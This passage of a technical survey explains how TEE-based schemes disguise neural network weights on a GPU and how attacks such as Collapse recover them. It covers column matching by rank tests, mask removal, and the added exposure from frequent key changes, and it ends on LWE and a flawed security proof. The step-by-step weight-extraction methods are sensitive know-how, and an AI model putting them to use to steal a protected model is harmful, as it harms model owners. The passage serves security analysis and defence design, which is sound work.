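| $\Pi D = D'\,\Pi$ | A shuffle and a scaling can change places if the scale factors move with their columns |
| $(W+L)M = WM + L'$ | Scaling or shuffling a low-rank mask doesn't raise its rank |
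| $(W+S)M = WM + S'$ | Scaling or shuffling a sparse mask doesn't add nonzero entries |
| $L_1 + L_2 = L_{12}$ | The rank of the sum is at most the sum of the ranks |
| $S_1 + S_2 = S_{12}$ | The number of nonzero entries is at most the sum of the two numbers |

A matrix with two columns, a and b, illustrates the third rule. Swapping the columns gives (b, a), and then multiplying the first by 2 and the second by 7 gives (2b, 7a). Multiplying a by 7 and b by 2 before swapping gives the same matrix.

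Take an owner who adds a low-rank mask, shuffles the columns, adds a sparse mask, scales the columns and shuffles them again. The rules turn these five steps into

$$\bigl((W+L)\,\Pi_1 + S\bigr)D\,\Pi_2 = (W + L + S\,\Pi_1^{-1})\,\Pi_1 D\,\Pi_2 = (W + L + S')\,D'\,\Pi_{12},$$

with $S' = S\,\Pi_1^{-1}$, $D' = \Pi_1 D\,\Pi_1^{-1}$ and $\Pi_{12} = \Pi_1\Pi_2$. The adversary faces the same problem as if the owner had used each operation once.

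Repeated scaling or shuffling therefore doesn't help the owner. Repeated masks accumulate, since two rank-2 masks can make a rank-4 mask, but each one adds to the TEE's arithmetic. The theorem covers only combinations that require far less computation in the TEE than running the layer itself would, which rules out adding low-rank masks until they are as good as a dense one.

Zhou and colleagues call the formula the "security boundary" of the four operations. The definition is algebraic. A scheme is the boundary of a set of operations if it is efficient and every efficient combination of those operations is a special case of it. A designer who uses only these four operations therefore can't do better than the best choice of $S$, $L$, $D$ and $\Pi$. The proof doesn't model an attacker, so the theorem limits how strong such schemes can be but doesn't show that any of them is strong.

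### Schemes inside and outside the formula

Zhou and colleagues map seven published schemes onto the formula. NNSplitter and Magnitude use only $S$, LoRO only $L$, TransLinkGuard only $\Pi$, and SOTER and TSQP only $D$. TransLinkGuard shuffles the rows of some matrices, but this is the same operation on the transposed matrix.

ArrowCloak is the only one of the seven that combines operations. Its exposed weights are $(WD + vq^{\top})\,\Pi$, where $v$ is the shared mask vector and $q$ holds the coefficients. Moving the scaling outside the brackets gives

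$$(WD + vq^{\top})\,\Pi = (W + vq^{\top}D^{-1})\,D\,\Pi,$$

which is the general formula with a rank-1 mask and no sparse mask. Tempo, KV-Shield and CoreGuard aren't among the seven, but the formulas that Wang and colleagues give for them contain only scaling and shuffling, so they fit too.

The mapping covers only what each scheme does to a weight matrix. It leaves out the layers that SOTER keeps in the TEE, the special training in TSQP and the masks that TransLinkGuard puts on the data traffic.

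Some schemes don't fit at all. GroupCover multiplies groups of columns by small secret matrices, so each exposed column combines several private ones. ShadowNet's mask is neither sparse nor low-rank. Schemes that disguise both the rows and the columns of the same matrix don't fit either, and the replacement that Zhou and colleagues propose is one of these. They don't discuss *Amulet* (2025), which claims an information-theoretic proof that its disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. Amulet's TEE exchanges data with the untrusted side only before and after the whole inference, so a formula for correcting one layer at a time doesn't obviously apply to it.

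### Lining up the columns of two views

A view is one disguised version of a weight matrix, as the GPU sees it under one set of keys. Collapse starts from several views of the same matrix,

$$\widetilde{W}_t = (W + S + L_t)\,D_t\,\Pi_t, \qquad t = 1, \dots, T.$$

The low-rank mask, the scaling and the order are new in each view, while the sparse mask stays the same. The adversary first works out which columns correspond across views. Comparing the columns' directions won't show this, because each view has a different low-rank mask.

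Collapse counts independent directions instead. The rank of a set of columns is the number left after removing, one at a time, any column that is a weighted sum of the remaining ones. The adversary picks $k$ columns from each of two views and computes the rank of all $2k$ columns together.

With 32 columns from each view and masks of rank 2, the joined set has 64 columns. If both groups come from the same 32 private columns, these contribute 32 directions and the masks contribute two per view, so the rank is $32 + 4 = 36$. If one column doesn't match, the two groups contain 33 different private columns and the rank is 37. In general, $s$ mismatches give a rank of $k + s + 2r$, as long as this is no more than $2k$. Scaling doesn't change the rank, because multiplying a column by a number doesn't add a direction.

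| Private columns that the two groups share | Rank of the 64 joined columns |
|---|---|
| 32 | 36 |
| 31 | 37 |
| 20 | 48 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 4 or fewer | 64 |

The rank can't exceed the number of columns, so the test can't distinguish overlaps of four or fewer columns. This matters at the start, when the adversary has to guess. Two random groups of 32 columns from a 768-column matrix share more than four less than 1% of the time. With groups of 80, the size that Zhou and colleagues suggest for BERT-base, the chance is about 94%.

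From there, the adversary builds up the full matching:

1. They draw a random group of columns from each view, and draw again if the rank shows no measurable overlap.
2. They replace columns in the second group one at a time and keep each replacement that lowers the rank, until the two groups match completely.
3. They remove one column from each group. If the remaining columns still match completely, the two removed columns come from the same private column. Repeating this pairs up the whole group.
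4. They add one unmatched column to each group. If the groups still match completely, the new columns are a pair. They continue until every column has a partner.

Step 4 takes most of the computation. For a 768-by-768 matrix and groups of 80, it requires at most about 237,000 rank calculations on small matrices. Computed weights contain rounding errors, so the attack uses a threshold to decide which directions are large enough to count.

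### Removing the masks

Once four views are in the same column order, the adversary looks for the mask directions. With rank-2 masks, they choose two disjoint groups of four columns. Taking the first group from both views 1 and 2 gives eight columns, which span a space containing the four private columns and four mask directions, two from each view. The second group spans a space with four different private columns and the same four mask directions, so the directions that lie in both spaces are the mask directions. The adversary does the same with views 3 and 4.

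Let $B_{12}$ and $B_{34}$ be matrices whose columns are the mask directions for the two pairs of views. If $y_1$ and $y_3$ are the versions of one private column in views 1 and 3, then

$$y_1 = \gamma\,y_3 + B_{12}\,\alpha - B_{34}\,\beta.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the ratio of the two secret scales, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each contain four unknowns. A column of BERT-base gives at least 768 equations for these nine unknowns. After solving the equations, the adversary subtracts the mask $B_{12}\,\alpha$ from view 1, which leaves the column of $W + S$ multiplied only by its secret scale.

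One pair of views wouldn't give an exact answer, because the adversary can't fully separate the private weights from the masks within that pair's four mask directions. The other pair supplies the missing part because its mask directions are different.

The adversary uses the public checkpoint and labelled data only in the last stage. They find the original order as in ArrowMatch and estimate each column's scale by least squares. If an entry differs from the checkpoint by much more than is normal for its row and column, they replace it with the public value. They then fine-tune the result on the labelled data.

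The method's intersection step needs $6r$ independent directions, so at width 768 it can't work for ranks above 128. If the owner used a higher rank, the TEE would have to do more than a quarter of BERT-base's protected arithmetic.

### How well Collapse works

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on image classification with ViT-Base and on three language tasks with BERT-base and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The attack used labelled data for at most 1% of the training set. The six defences were the weight transformations of five published schemes and the general formula with all four operations. The table shows averages over the ten combinations of model and task.

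| Disguise | Surrogate accuracy | Share of the black-box to white-box gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| LoRO (low-rank mask) | 90.6% | 98% |
| TransLinkGuard (shuffle) | 90.6% | 98% |
| NNSplitter (sparse mask) | 90.5% | 98% |
| TSQP (scaling) | 90.5% | 98% |
| ArrowCloak (low-rank mask, scaling and shuffle) | 90.3% | 97% |
| All four operations | 90.0% | 96% |

The white-box average was 91.11% and the black-box average was 62.51%. In all 60 cases, the surrogate came within three percentage points of the white-box adversary. Using all four operations instead of one lowered the average by only about half a point. Even that difference may be chance, because each result comes from a single run. A few surrogates scored slightly above the white-box adversary, which also suggests some random variation.

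Comparing several views matters only for the three disguises with a low-rank mask. NNSplitter, TransLinkGuard and TSQP keep the same keys, and one view is enough to attack them. For LoRO, the result differs greatly from Xiong's own test, where the surrogates did worse than black-box ones.

High surrogate accuracy could come from good fine-tuning rather than accurate recovery of the weights. To check this, Zhou and colleagues attacked the full formula on BERT-base with MNLI three times and compared the results of each stage with the true secrets. On average, the attack matched all the columns across views and then returned all of them to their original positions. The recovered low-rank masks were 99.97% similar to the real ones. Of the entries the attack marked as part of the sparse mask, 99.4% were correct, and it found 99.2% of all the altered entries. The adversary therefore had nearly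 all the private weights, apart from their exact scales, before fine-tuning began.

### Why new keys give more away

Designers of obfuscation schemes usually recommend changing the keys, typically to stop an adversary from collecting many observations made with the same key. Wang and colleagues, for example, have the owner update ArrowCloak's keys after a fixed period to make it more secure. This advice is sound for encrypted messages because each message is new, but a deployed model's weights stay the same, so every new key produces another disguised copy of the same secret.

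One view of a 768-by-768 matrix gives the adversary 589,824 known numbers. These depend on 589,824 private weights, 3,072 numbers that define a rank-2 mask, 768 scales and an order. The unknowns outnumber the equations, so one view doesn't determine the weights. A second view adds 589,824 equations but only 3,840 new secret numbers and a new order, so the equations now outnumber the unknowns. That doesn't guarantee a unique solution, but Collapse gives a way to solve this system, except for the order, the scales and the fixed sparse mask.

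Zhou and colleagues point out that more frequent key changes can therefore make a model easier to steal. An owner who changes the keys once a month gives the adversary four views within three months, while one who changes them every few inferences provides four almost immediately. The views can also come from different machines. If a supplier gives every customer the same model with different low-rank masks, scales and orders, four customers who compare their copies should be able to run the attack even if the supplier never changes the keys.

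This exact method uses four views, but a determined adversary could probably manage with fewer. With three views, the mask directions of view 1 are those that the pair of views 1 and 2 shares with the pair of views 1 and 3. The adversary could find the directions of view 2 in a similar way and then solve for both masks. With two views, they could discard the four mask directions and use public values there, losing the fine-tuning in only four of 768 dimensions. In tests by Liu and colleagues, losing 64 dimensions still left a close copy.

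### Compared with attacks that need one view

Refusing to change the keys doesn't make these schemes safe, because other attacks need only one view.

| Attack | Views | Disguises it removes | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowMatch | 1 | Scaling and shuffling | Public checkpoint, labelled data |
| ArrowRevelio | 1 | Scaling, shuffling and a low-rank mask that stands out | Public checkpoint |
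| Collapse | 4 with a low-rank mask, otherwise 1 | All four operations | Public checkpoint, labelled data |

ArrowRevelio breaks ArrowCloak from a single view, so ArrowCloak fails even if its keys never change. Collapse uses exact relations between columns, so it can also find a mask too weak to stand out. It could therefore still find the mask of an owner who tried to evade ArrowRevelio by spreading the mask over many weak directions.

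Key changes may do the most harm to models trained from scratch, which have no public checkpoint for an adversary to compare with. Collapse removes the low-rank masks before it uses the checkpoint, so four views would leave such a model protected only by its scaling, its shuffle and a fixed sparse mask. Zhou and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models, and it is still unknown whether an adversary could finish the theft without a checkpoint.

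### Which keys can change safely

An owner could keep the masks fixed and change only the scales and the order. The adversary would then learn almost nothing from a new view, because they could have made a similar one by rescaling and reordering the columns they already had. At most, they could average over many views to find the columns' true lengths, which they can already estimate from the checkpoint. But because the adversary could make similar changes themselves, these changes don't protect the weights from an attack that works on the first view.

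Another option is to keep the mask directions fixed and change only how much of each direction goes into each column. The private weights' components in those directions would then stay hidden regardless of the number of views. But with a rank-2 mask, this hides only two of 768 dimensions.

The owner could also change everything, including the sparse mask. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues describe how to adapt Collapse to this case, but they report no experiment. The altered entries now differ between views, which raises the rank even when the columns match. The adversary therefore repeats each rank test on small random sets of rows and takes the lowest rank that keeps appearing, because sets without altered entries give the correct rank. Sets with a higher rank probably contain altered entries, and after many tests the positions that appear in them most consistently reveal the sparse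 mask. The adversary excludes these positions when removing the low-rank masks.

Whether this works depends on how sparse the mask is. With groups of 80 columns and rank-2 masks, the test has to distinguish rank 84 from rank 85, which takes at least 85 rows, or 13,600 entries across both groups. NNSplitter alters about 0.002% of the weights, so a random sample would contain 0.27 altered entries on average, and about three samples in four would contain none. If the mask altered 1% of the weights, a sample would contain about 136 altered entries, and the adversary would almost never find a sample without any. The appendix's claim that the attack succeeds therefore looks plausible for very sparse masks, but not for denser ones with groups of this size.

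A denser mask that changes with every key could expose more of the true weights, though. A fixed sparse mask hides the same entries in every view, so the adversary has to fill them in with public values. If the mask instead alters a random 1% of the entries each time, nearly every entry hidden in one view is intact in the next. An adversary could then collect the true values from several views after lining up the columns in some other way, for example by first removing the low-rank mask as ArrowRevelio does and then matching the columns to the checkpoint.

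By contrast, the random numbers that mask the data sent to the GPU must be new for each input, because the data changes each time. Saini and colleagues attacked a system similar to TransLinkGuard that built these numbers from a fixed, precomputed set of noise vectors to save time. They recovered the secret orders one layer at a time by sending chosen inputs, and then recovered all the weights.

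## Mixing weight vectors with one another

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all rely on each exposed column containing one private column, however the TEE has scaled, moved or masked it. Some newer schemes combine several private columns, so an exposed column no longer has a single public counterpart. In published tests, surrogates built against these schemes average close to or below the black-box baseline. But the tests mostly used attacks written for older schemes, and the structure of the new ones suggests other attacks that nobody has reported trying.

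### Mixing in groups

The TEE mixes columns by multiplying $W$ on the right by a secret invertible matrix $M$. Each column of $\widetilde{W} = WM$ is then a weighted sum of private columns, and the TEE recovers the output by multiplying the GPU's result by $M^{-1}$. Multiplying by a dense $M^{-1}$ would cancel the reduction in the TEE's computation, as a dense mask does, so the TEE needs an $M$ whose inverse takes much less arithmetic to apply.

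Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GroupCover*, mix columns only within groups. Wang and colleagues summarise the scheme in a formula. The owner sorts the $n$ columns into $k$ groups by clustering, which puts columns together according to the distances between them. Each group $W^{(i)}$ has $n/k$ columns and its own secret mixing matrix $A_i$, and a shuffle then hides which exposed columns belong together. With the columns as vectors,

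$$\widetilde{W} = \bigl[\,W^{(1)}A_1,\ \dots,\ W^{(k)}A_k\,\bigr]\,\Pi.$$

The TEE undoes the shuffle and multiplies the outputs of each group by $A_i^{-1}$. This takes $(n/k)^2$ multiplications per group, or $n^2/k$ in total, so the TEE does $1/k$ of the layer's original arithmetic. With four groups of 192 columns at width 768, that is 147,456 multiplications per token, a quarter of the full product. Wang and colleagues describe $k$ as a small constant, which is why they don't consider the scheme lightweight.

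### GroupCover's attack and its defence

Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed GroupCover after finding a weakness in earlier schemes that they call the "fragility of randomness". Their attack recovered about 97% of the secret model. *MirageNet* reuses the attack and reports that it works differently depending on how much of the model the owner has disguised.

If the owner has altered only a few weights, the adversary sorts all the weights by value. Trained weights form a smooth curve, which altered weights tend to interrupt with clusters. The adversary then retrains only the weights in those clusters. If the owner has disguised every weight, the adversary compares the exposed weights with a public model by cosine similarity and reverses simple operations such as SOTER's scaling. In both cases, the adversary finishes by training on the victim's answers to queries.

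Mixing disrupts the cosine comparison because the columns in a group hide one another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that GroupCover provides protection comparable to the black-box level, with 19% overhead and a negligible loss of accuracy.

*MirageNet* reports a second test, on image networks. Surrogates averaged 1.14 times the black-box accuracy when attacking GroupCover and 2.60 times when attacking an unprotected model, so the attack closed roughly 9% of the gap between black-box and unprotected accuracy. GroupCover's overhead was higher in this test, and it ran at 56% of the speed of an unprotected split between TEE and GPU.

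### Guessing the groups

Zhou and colleagues object that GroupCover doesn't choose its groups at random. Fine-tuning hardly changes the columns, so the distances between them are nearly the same in the public and private models. An adversary who clusters the public checkpoint in the same way may get nearly the same groups. This objection is still untested. Zhou and colleagues did not test it, Wang and colleagues left GroupCover out of their experiments, and *MirageNet* used the older attack.

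The argument is still strong, because the rest of the attack would be ordinary linear algebra. The adversary first has to assign each exposed column to a group. An exposed column is a weighted sum of the private columns in its group, so nearly all of its length lies in the space spanned by the corresponding public columns. If the adversary tried a wrong group of 16 unrelated columns, only about $\sqrt{16/768} \approx 14\%$ of the exposed column's length would lie in their span, and for a wrong group of 192, about half would.

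The adversary then finds the mixing matrix that best turns the public columns into the exposed ones, and undoes it:

$$\widehat{A}_i = \arg\min_A \bigl\|W_{\text{pre}}^{(i)}A - \widetilde{W}^{(i)}\bigr\|^2, \qquad \widehat{W}^{(i)} = \widetilde{W}^{(i)}\widehat{A}_i^{-1}.$$

For example, let the public columns of a group be $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and suppose that fine-tuning changed them to $(1,0,0.1)$ and $(0,1,0.2)$. The owner mixes them with

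$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first exposed column is the sum of the two private columns, $(1,1,0.3)$. The second is twice the first private column plus three times the second, $(2,3,0.8)$. The best fit with the public columns gives exactly the weights 1 and 1 for the first exposed column and 2 and 3 for the second. These weights give the adversary $A$, who then computes $3(1,1,0.3) - (2,3,0.8) = (1,0,0.1)$, the first private column including its fine-tuning. The adversary recovers the second private column in the same way.

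The fit was exact because fine-tuning changed only the third coordinate, where the public columns are zero. The adversary can't distinguish a change within the span of the public columns from a different choice of $A$, so the reconstruction uses the public values for that part. Mixing a group of $g$ columns therefore hides the fine-tuning in about $g$ of 768 dimensions.

| Columns per group | TEE multiplications per token | Share of the full product | Share of dimensions hidden once the groups are known |
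|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,536 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 12,288 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 64 | 49,152 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 192 | 147,456 | 25% | 25% |
| 768 | 589,824 | 100% | 100% |

If the adversary finds the groups, the share of a square matrix's dimensions that the owner can hide equals the share of the arithmetic done in the TEE. To hide a quarter of the dimensions, the owner must do a quarter of the arithmetic there. Low-rank masks have a similar trade-off. GroupCover's security therefore depends on keeping the groups secret, and choosing them by distance makes them harder to keep secret.

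### MirageNet

*MirageNet* describes a scheme, named ConvShatter, for convolutional image networks. A kernel is another word for one of the network's filters. Instead of mixing private kernels with one another, ConvShatter mixes each of them with random kernels that the whole layer shares. For each layer, the owner

1. rearranges the input channels of all the kernels in one secret order;
2. generates some random kernels, of which a few will be shared and the rest are decoys;
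3. adds up the shared kernels $K_j$, weighted by secret coefficients $c_j$ between 0 and 1, and subtracts the sum from every private kernel $W_i$;
4. puts the altered kernels, the shared kernels and the decoys on the GPU, with their order shuffled.

The exposed version of kernel $i$ is therefore

$$W'_i = W_i - C, \qquad C = \sum_j c_j K_j.$$

Convolution is linear, so the GPU can apply all the kernels separately. The TEE multiplies the results of the shared kernels by the secret coefficients and sums them, adds the total to the result of each altered kernel, discards the decoys' results and restores the order. The coefficients and the orders take up little space in the TEE, but it also stores the precomputed effect of the random numbers that mask the input, and this effect is as large as the layer's output. Precomputing it requires fixing the random numbers in advance, which Saini and colleagues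 exploited in another system.

The tests covered AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet50 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The adversary had between 1% and 10% of the training data.

| Defence | Surrogate accuracy relative to black-box |
|---|---|
| None | 2.60 |
| Magnitude | 2.44 |
| SOTER | 2.25 |
| ShadowNet | 1.95 |
| GroupCover | 1.14 |
| ConvShatter | 0.56 |

*MirageNet* reports no loss of accuracy and 71% of the speed of the unprotected split, compared with 56% for GroupCover. The MirageNet paper is evidently an unfinished draft, because its abstract still contains an instruction to replace the figure for the reduction in overhead.

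As with LoRO, a score below 1 mainly shows that the attack was weak. In the same paper, disguising 25% to 33% of the layers typically brought surrogates close to random guessing. But at least two-thirds of the layers were still readable, and the adversary could have filled in the others from a public model. When SOTER withheld a random 20% of the layers, an adversary who filled them in this way closed 82% of the gap.

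ConvShatter also has a structural weakness. It subtracts the same $C$ from every kernel in a layer, so the difference between two exposed kernels equals the difference between the private ones:

$$W'_1 - W'_2 = (W_1 - C) - (W_2 - C) = W_1 - W_2.$$

If the private kernels are $(3,0)$ and $(1,4)$ and $C$ is $(5,-2)$, the GPU holds $(-2,2)$ and $(-4,6)$. Their difference is $(2,-4)$, the same as the difference between the private kernels. An adversary can therefore remove $C$ by subtracting the average altered kernel from each altered kernel, which is how ArrowRevelio begins. The public checkpoint then gives a good estimate of the private average. The adversary can also look for the secret coefficients, because the shared kernels are in GPU memory.

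The decoys and shuffles would complicate this attack, but the altered kernels all contain the same large component, so they should resemble one another in a way that random kernels don't. The channel order is also the same for every kernel in the layer, which lets the adversary combine evidence from all of them. *MirageNet* describes a variant with different coefficients for each kernel, so differences between kernels would no longer cancel $C$. But all the masks would still be sums of kernels that the adversary can see and project out. *MirageNet* doesn't report either attack.

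### Mixing pairs of columns

After breaking the older schemes with Collapse, Zhou and colleagues proposed two new operations. The first mixes columns with a sparse matrix

$$M = P_1D_1 + P_2D_2,$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are permutation matrices and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal. Every column of $M$ has at most two nonzero entries, so every exposed column combines at most two private ones.

Not every matrix of this form has a sparse inverse. If column 1 mixes with column 2, column 2 with column 3, and so on in a ring, the inverse generally has no zeros at all. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by dividing the columns into separate pairs and mixing each pair with a block

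$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \alpha \\ \beta & 1+\alpha\beta \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is $(1+\alpha\beta) - \alpha\beta = 1$, so the inverse always exists and is just as sparse. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the block is the matrix $A$ from the GroupCover example, and in the form above it is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

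Take the input $(1,2)$ and the weights from earlier examples, for which the correct output is $(3,9)$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \widetilde{W} = WM = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 9 \\ 4 & 12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The GPU returns $(12, 33)$. The TEE multiplies this by $M^{-1}$ and gets $3 \times 12 - 33 = 3$ and $-2 \times 12 + 33 = 9$.

At width 768, the recovery takes 1,536 multiplications per token, as many as removing a rank-1 mask. For a BERT-base layer, the TEE took 11.6 milliseconds to do the recovery and 4.1 milliseconds to undo a shuffle.

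Mixing pairs of columns would probably not be enough on its own. An exposed column that mixes two perpendicular columns of equal length in equal parts has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. A private column's similarity to its second-closest public column averages only 0.2. An adversary who looked for the two best matches should therefore find most pairs, even if the owner chose them at random. The fit used against GroupCover would then recover the private columns in all but two of 768 dimensions.

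### Mixing rows as well

The second operation closes this route by mixing the rows of $W$ too. The TEE uses separate mixing matrices for the two sides, $M_X$ and $M_W$, and also applies $M_X$ to the input:

$$\widetilde{X} = XM_X, \qquad \widetilde{W} = M_X^{-1}WM_W, \qquad \widetilde{X}\widetilde{W} = XM_XM_X^{-1}WM_W = XWM_W.$$

The mixing of the rows cancels inside the GPU's product, and the TEE only has to remove $M_W$. To continue the example, keep $M_W = M$ and let

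$$M_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_X^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The TEE sends $\widetilde{X} = (3,5)$, and the GPU holds

$$\widetilde{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 9 \\ 4 & 12 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 6 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The product is again $(12,33)$, and the TEE recovers $(3,9)$ from it as before. At width 768, mixing the input and recovering the output together take 3,072 multiplications per token.

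Each entry of $\widetilde{W}$ now combines up to four private entries from two rows and two columns. Comparing whole columns with public ones no longer works, because their entries have changed too. The full scheme, which Zhou and colleagues call $O_{\text{ext}}$, puts the older masks inside the mixing:

$$\widetilde{W} = M_X^{-1}(W + L + S)M_W.$$

They prove that every efficient combination of the old and new operations has this form. Like their first theorem, this result doesn't show that any such scheme is secure.

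### How the two-sided scheme was tested

Zhou and colleagues attacked the new scheme with Collapse, using the same settings as for the older schemes. With mixing, an exposed column no longer has a partner in another view, so Collapse's first step fails and the later steps start from a wrong arrangement.

The table compares the results with the two baselines. A negative share means that the surrogate did worse than a black-box one.

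| Model and task | Black-box | Collapse against $O_{\text{ext}}$ | Ratio | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 68.44% | 53.40% | 0.78 | −68% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 45.80% | 35.86% | 0.78 | −26% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 58.20% | 59.97% | 1.03 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 66.41% | 66.99% | 1.01 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, QNLI | 62.11% | 70.75% | 1.14 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.17% | 66.94% | 1.31 | 37% |
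| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.36% | 74.74% | 1.03 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, QNLI | 67.58% | 67.48% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 69.53% | 63.96% | 0.92 | −21% |
| Average | 62.40% | 62.23% | 1.00 | |

Collapse came close to the white-box baseline on every task against the older schemes, so the new operations do stop it. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the average ratio of 1.00 that the attack gained no accuracy from the exposed weights. They also say the scheme does even better on smaller models such as ViT-Base, where the ratio is 0.78.

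A ratio below 1 isn't extra protection, however, because the adversary can fine-tune the public checkpoint instead. When the repair fails, Collapse fine-tunes partly scrambled weights, which are a worse starting point than the checkpoint. On CIFAR-100, Collapse got 53.40%, while fine-tuning the checkpoint got 68.44%.

The low scores also pull down the average. If the adversary runs both methods and keeps the better surrogate for each task, the average is 65.6%, about three points above the black-box baseline. The gain may not come from a leak. The black-box score for Qwen2.5-0.5B on SST-2 is close to guessing, but the larger Qwen model scored 69.53% with the same amount of data, so the smaller model's training run may have failed. Repeated runs would show whether the gains of 9 and 16 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B come from the exposed weights or from chance.

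### Known attacks and adapted ones

Zhou and colleagues say that they tried no attack adapted to the new scheme, and they don't claim that it is secure in general. Their definition of security is much stricter than the test, because it lets the adversary use any attack that runs in a reasonable time, including choosing queries based on earlier observations.

ArrowCloak's results against ArrowMatch were similar to those of $O_{\text{ext}}$ against Collapse, but Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak a year later. A defence built to violate one of an attack's assumptions will pass a test against that attack, even if it leaves the private weights exposed in another way.

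For two-sided mixing, an adapted attack could start from the relation

$$M_X\widetilde{W} = (W + L + S)M_W.$$

An adversary who ignores the masks and replaces $W$ with the public checkpoint gets an approximate equation in which only $M_X$ and $M_W$ are unknown. At width 768, these matrices contain 3,072 nonzero numbers, while $\widetilde{W}$ provides 589,824 equations. If the adversary knew which rows and columns the owner had paired, the equations would be linear and easy to solve. Finding the pairs is harder, and how much harder is an open question. The data traffic might help the adversary find them, because each column of $XM_X$ combines only two columns of $X$. The adversary could estimate $X$ by running the public checkpoint on the same text, unless the TEE also masks the data with random numbers.

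The owner could make the pairs harder to find by mixing repeatedly, with a shuffle between rounds. Shuffling several times is equivalent to shuffling once, but each round of mixing can double the number of private columns combined in an exposed column. Ten rounds are enough to mix all 768 private columns into every exposed column. Undoing the rounds one at a time takes 15,360 multiplications per token, 2.6% of the number in the full product.

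*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, alternates random permutations with block-diagonal Householder matrices, which reflect small groups of columns and are their own inverses. Disguised data can pass through several disguised layers in a row, so the GPU needs the TEE less often. The paper reports speeds up to 13.8 times those of earlier obfuscation schemes.

Reflections and shuffles preserve lengths and angles, which may help an adversary. If an owner mixed only the columns this way, the inner product of any two rows of $W$ would stay the same after any number of rounds. Mixing the rows as well would hide these products but still leave the singular values of $W$ unchanged. The secret matrix would also have far fewer free parameters than a random matrix of the same size, because the TEE must be able to undo it with little compute.

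## Masks that rest on a cryptographic hardness assumption

The mixing schemes have withstood only attacks written for other schemes, so a new attack could still break them. Cryptographers usually ask for a proof that breaking a scheme would require solving a mathematical problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. Wang and colleagues claimed such a proof for ArrowCloak in 2025, but two groups found flaws in it a year later. Other masks do have a sound proof. They look like the dense random masks that take the TEE as much arithmetic to remove as the layer itself, but a hidden structure lets the key holder remove them with less. They require integer arithmetic and a lot of memory, and a simple version saves little at the width of BERT-base.

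### What a proof has to show

Cryptographers call this kind of proof a reduction. The designer must show that any program that recovers the private weights from what the GPU holds could be used to solve the hard problem. This requires a way to turn an instance of the problem into something that passes for disguised weights, and a way to translate the program's answer into a solution. If nobody can solve the hard problem in a reasonable time, then no fast program can recover the weights.

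The instance must end up looking like weights that the scheme would really produce, because the program may fail on anything else.

A strong security proof for a mask would show that nobody can tell the exposed weights from random numbers in a reasonable time. The exposed weights would then be no more useful for building a surrogate than numbers the adversary made up. Proving only that nobody can recover the exact weights is too weak, because the adversary only needs a copy that behaves like the original.

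### Learning with Errors

Many modern encryption schemes rest on a problem called Learning with Errors (LWE). The secret $s$ is a list of whole numbers, and all arithmetic wraps around at a number $Q$, the modulus, as hours wrap around at 12. The adversary sees many equations about the secret. Each has random, public coefficients $a$ and a result $b$ that is slightly wrong:

$$b = a \cdot s + e \pmod Q,$$

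where $e$ is a small random error. For example, let $Q = 17$ and $s = (4, 7)$, with errors of −1, 0 or 1.

| Public coefficients | Exact result | After wrapping at 17 | Error | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 34 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| (3, 11) | 89 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| (8, 6) | 74 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (13, 9) | 115 | 13 | +1 | 14 |

Without the errors, any two of these equations would give the secret. An adversary who treats the first two published results as exact gets $(6, 11)$, which is wrong in both entries. The adversary can detect the mistake because $(6, 11)$ would give 12 in the third equation instead of 6, but can't tell from this which results to correct. In this small case, the adversary can try all 289 possible secrets. When the secret has many hundreds of entries and the errors are large enough, no known method finds it in a feasible time.

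The wrapping is essential to the security of LWE. If the published results were the unwrapped values 35, 88, 74 and 116, ordinary least squares would give 4.17 and 6.85, which round to the secret. Liu and colleagues cite a proof by Bootle and others that, under mild conditions, least squares also recovers the secret efficiently in large instances. Neural network weights are real numbers that don't wrap around, so writing them in the form of an LWE equation isn't enough to give them the protection of LWE.

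### Why the proof for ArrowCloak fails

ArrowCloak's scaling, mask and shuffle together amount to multiplying $W$ by one secret matrix $T$, so $\widetilde{W} = WT$. Wang and colleagues rearranged this relation as

$$W_{\text{pre}} = \widetilde{W}\,T^{-1} + (W_{\text{pre}} - W)$$

and matched each part to a part of LWE.

| Part of LWE | Counterpart in ArrowCloak |
|---|---|
| Public coefficients | Exposed weights $\widetilde{W}$ |
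| Secret | $T^{-1}$ |
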